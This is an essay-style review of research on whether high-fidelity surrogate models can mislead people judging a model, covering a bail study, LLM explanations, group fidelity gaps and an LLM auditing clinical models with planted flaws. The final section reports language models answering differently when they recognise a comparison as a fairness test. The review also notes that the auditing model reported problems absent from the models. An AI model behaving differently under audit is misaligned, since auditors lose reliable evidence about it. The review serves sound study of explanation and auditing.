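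One way to predict which surrogates people will trust is to assume that people judge a surrogate mainly by the features it uses. They expect some features, such as a defendant's record, object to others, such as race, and are indifferent to the rest. A surrogate is acceptable if it contains the expected features and none of the objectionable ones. On this assumption, people will trust a model if its surrogate is acceptable and matches the model closely enough.

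The first theorem shows that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still mislead. In the proof, every case has an expected feature, x₁, and an objectionable feature, x₂, which always have the same value. The target decides "yes" if x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate decides "yes" if x₁ ≥ 0. They agree on every case that occurs, but the surrogate doesn't reveal that the target uses the objectionable feature.

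The second theorem shows that the two features need not match exactly. Let L(E, B) be the share of cases on which the best unrestricted surrogate E disagrees with the target. Let ε_R be the share on which the target disagrees with the best model that uses only acceptable features. Finally, let ε_A be the fidelity lost when a readable copy of that second model must also be acceptable. Then an acceptable surrogate exists that disagrees with the target on at most

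L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A

of cases. If this is within the error that people tolerate, the surrogate can mislead them. With values of 2%, 1% and 1%, for example, the bound is 5%, so a surrogate that never mentions race would match at least 95% of the decisions of a model that uses it.

The important quantity is ε_R, which is small when the hidden feature can be reconstructed from the others. This may often be possible for text, since names, places and dialect can indicate a writer's background.

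### Law students and a bail model

For the experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in US state courts. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 said they knew the bail process in depth and 31 said they were somewhat familiar with it. The students first marked which of 37 features a model should and should not use. They objected most to race and gender, and they most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

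The target model was a set of rules that used race and gender but neither of the two most wanted features. Because people could read these rules, the researchers could compare reactions to the model and to its surrogates. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw the model or one of three surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
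|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | 97.3% | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second surrogate | 98.9% | Included | Included | 10% |
| Third surrogate | 98.2% | Left out | Included | 88% |

The third surrogate made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as the model's actual rules did. The three surrogates' fidelity differed by at most 1.6 percentage points, so fidelity cannot explain the difference in trust. In the written reasons they gave, students also mainly cited whether race and gender appeared. The effect occurred even though the researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

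The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups were small. The percentages are consistent with 1 of 11 students trusting the model's own rules and 8 of 9 trusting the model after seeing the third surrogate. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two proportions runs from about 1.5 to 64.

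The third surrogate would still be useful for forecasting, because it correctly predicts 98.2% of the model's decisions. But it misled students who had to decide whether the model was fit to use, a task closer to certification. Research on "fairwashing" shows that people could exploit this weakness deliberately. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for giving a false impression that a model respects ethical values.

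### Trust in explanations of language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the bail experiment with a surrogate of a language model. The closest test, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), used written explanations instead of a surrogate. High school graduates judged whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and 25 people saw each type of explanation.

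| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so the five-point rise in accepted wrong answers could easily be chance. If two-sided explanations do help, developers may get the same benefit by presenting a surrogate together with cases where it fails.

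People may also struggle to notice a bad explanation when they have nothing to compare it with. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), unfaithful explanations of a language model's answers reduced trust when participants ranked several responses, but not when they rated one at a time. Each student in the bail experiment saw only one explanation. In the user study by Gajcin and colleagues, people rated one set of rules as more useful even though it did not significantly improve their predictions.

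*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used language models instead of human participants to measure how often explanations mislead. Several models predicted a target model's behavior from the target's explanation of its own answer. About 7% of explanations from frontier models and 15% from two small models misled every predictor.

### Losing what makes the model better

A surrogate can also mislead by missing the cases for which someone chose the more complex model. *Faithful to What?* examines this problem with a linearity score, defined as

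λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

where f is a neural network and g is the linear formula that comes closest to it. The score is the R² of the best linear surrogate.

A network trained to predict people's medical insurance costs had a score of 0.92, which means its surrogate copied it closely. Yet the surrogate predicted actual costs less well than a linear regression fitted directly to them. The surrogate explained 67% of the variance in costs, the regression 78%, and the network 87%.

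The surrogate missed 8% of the network's variation, about the size of the network's 9-point advantage over the regression, so a close copy can lose the whole advantage. A linear surrogate has to lose it, because no linear formula can fit the costs better than the best linear regression on the same data.

That does not explain why the surrogate did worse than the regression. If the network had predicted everyone's expected cost exactly, its best linear copy would have been the same formula as the regression. The further loss of 11 points must come from the network's own errors or from how the researcher fitted and tested the models.

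Fidelity also does not show whether the network or its surrogate predicts more accurately. In the paper's experiment on California house prices, fidelity was about 0.65 both in districts with typical incomes and in the richest tenth of districts. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the typical districts but more accurately in the richest ones.

The same problem can arise in content moderation. Suppose a platform replaces a word filter with a language model, and the two agree on 94% of posts. The old filter is then a surrogate for the new model with 94% fidelity, but it reproduces none of the model's improvements, which are all in the 6% of posts where the two disagree.

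### Worse copies for some groups

The missed cases can also be concentrated in one group of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, fitted local and global surrogates to models that predicted income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They calculated fidelity separately by sex or race.

All the local surrogates had an overall fidelity above 85%. But when LIME explained a neural network's bar exam predictions, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. The largest gap for global surrogates was 13.5 points, also on the bar exam data. Many other gaps were below two points, particularly when the target was a logistic regression. Local surrogates with fewer features tended to have larger gaps, so making a surrogate easier to read can make it less fair.

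Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how such errors distort a common measure of fairness, the difference between two groups' rates of a given decision. The target's difference is misstated by the surrogate's average error in one group minus its average error in the other. Within a group, errors add up if they go in the same direction and cancel if they go in opposite directions.

Suppose that 5% of posts on a forum are in a regional dialect, and a model removes 20% of those posts and 10% of all others. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that for every 100 dialect posts, it keeps 8 of the 20 that the model removes. The surrogate matches 99.6% of the model's decisions, but its removal rates for the two groups differ by 2 percentage points instead of 10.

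### Planted flaws in clinical models

A high-fidelity surrogate can still hide a flaw, so auditors need to know whether high fidelity at least makes flaws easier to find. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* tested this with planted flaws. The researchers trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or dependency, then made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated risk for a subgroup, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an implausible jump in risk at some value, such as a certain age.

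GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times without being told which ones were flawed. It could query the models but had no access to their internals. For each model it wrote a surrogate and a list of problems, and a program checked both.

The surrogates reproduced the models' log-odds with a mean R² of 0.976. Astra found the same 23 of the 24 flaws in all three runs.

| Type of model | Mean R² of the surrogates | Flaws found |
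|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 5 of 6 |
| Explainable boosting machine (a readable additive model) | 0.990 | 6 of 6 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 6 of 6 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 6 of 6 |

In this comparison, fidelity did not predict whether Astra found a flaw. The only flaw it missed was in the type of model that the surrogates matched best, and it found every flaw in the type they matched worst. But with only one miss and uniformly high fidelity, the study could not have revealed a moderate relationship. The missed flaw reversed the effect of a visual-spatial disorder on the risk of death. It was the smallest of the planted reversals, which may be why Astra overlooked it. A surrogate could have reproduced the reversed effect accurately without Astra recognizing it as a mistake.

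An earlier experiment by Liu and Yang (2026), reported in *Computation, not weight access*, covers a wider range of fidelity. They planted relationships in simulated clinical networks and had Astra write surrogates after reading the networks' weights without tools. For one small network, the surrogates' R² ranged from 0.41 to 0.89, yet they reproduced the planted relationship at about 90% of its true strength. For a larger network with a different planted relationship, R² was between 0.89 and 0.92, but the surrogates reproduced the relationship at only 51% to 66% of its strength.

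Fidelity and detection were still related. When Astra could run calculations, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, with an R² of at least 0.88. Without tools, on a network with 3,457 weights, it recovered one type of relationship in only one of three runs, with an R² below 0.4.

The stroke audit could also mislead people into distrusting sound models. Astra listed an average of 17.3 problems for the clean models and 10.0 for the flawed ones. The program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failures were real features of the model that were too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. The order of the list helped only when there was a flaw to find. Astra put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, but its first complaint about a clean model passed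 the check in only 6 of 24 runs.

An accurate description of a model can also mislead someone who takes it as a description of patients. Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that were not established medical knowledge. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. The models had learned many accidental patterns, and an accurate surrogate reproduces those too.

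### Whether better audits would prevent these mistakes

Defenders of surrogates can argue that these results show a need for better audits and do not count against surrogates themselves. Chlenski and colleagues, for instance, recommend testing a surrogate at the level of analysis it will be used for. On this argument, the mistake was to treat agreement on ordinary cases as evidence about something else.

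The bail results largely support this defense. The second surrogate included race and gender, had the highest fidelity of the three, and left students about as distrustful as the model's own rules did. An auditor could also have changed only a defendant's race and run the model again. In the example from the first theorem, giving x₁ and x₂ opposite signs makes the target and surrogate disagree every time. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students explore different explanations of the model, including ones organized by race and gender, and only one student trusted the model. Six students are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result is in the expected direction.

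These checks require someone to suspect the right feature. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searches for features instead of starting from a fixed list, then tests them by changing the inputs. On three decision tasks, it found known influences on language models, such as race and gender, and others that a standard audit might miss, such as the formality of the writing. The models' written reasoning did not mention these influences. The paper treats them as candidates for further checks, since changing one feature may alter others.

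Better auditing helps less with the insurance surrogate. Comparing it with an ordinary regression would immediately have revealed the problem, but a linear formula cannot express what the network added. The auditor would need a more complex surrogate, which would be harder to read. Auditors can partly address differences in fidelity between groups. They can report fidelity for each group, and Balagopalan and colleagues reduced some gaps by changing how they fitted the surrogates, though others remained. Both steps require knowing which groups to compare.

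The stroke audit supports the case for better auditing, but surrogates deserve little credit for its results. Astra found the flaws by querying the models, and its surrogates had a median of 128 terms, too many for a clinician to take in at a glance. A purpose-written script found all 24 flaws, with the advantage that its writers knew the three types of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. Still, its success shows that an auditor who knows what to look for may not need a readable copy of the whole model.

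Surrogates can make audits more efficient, though. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) estimated how much better a model ranks texts for one group than for another, measured as a difference in AUC. They fitted two surrogates to the scores the model had already returned, one with the largest difference that still fit those scores and one with the smallest. This gave a range for the true difference. Querying the model on the texts where the surrogates disagreed most then narrowed the range.

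With a deliberately biased toxicity classifier, this method needed 144 queries to estimate the difference to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. With GPT-4.1-mini, which inferred people's occupations from short biographies, the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The method uses disagreement among well-fitting surrogates to identify what the auditor does not yet know. But Hartmann and colleagues used neural networks as surrogates, so their result supports using surrogates for auditing, not as explanations that people can read. The ranges were also less reliable for GPT-4.1-mini, which differed more from its surrogates.

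Language models may also respond to the audit itself. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), five models declared a tie every time candidates differed only in a demographic attribute. These ties do not by themselves show that the models were fair, because the models also declared a tie every time the candidates differed only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby, and they usually described that comparison as a fairness or bias test. They never declared a tie when the comparison was disguised. The effect of the audit's format was comparable to or larger than that of any demographic attribute, although the estimates were too uncertain to show that it was reliably larger. An auditor who changes one attribute and sees no effect therefore has to repeat the test in a less recognizable form before concluding that the attribute does not matter.
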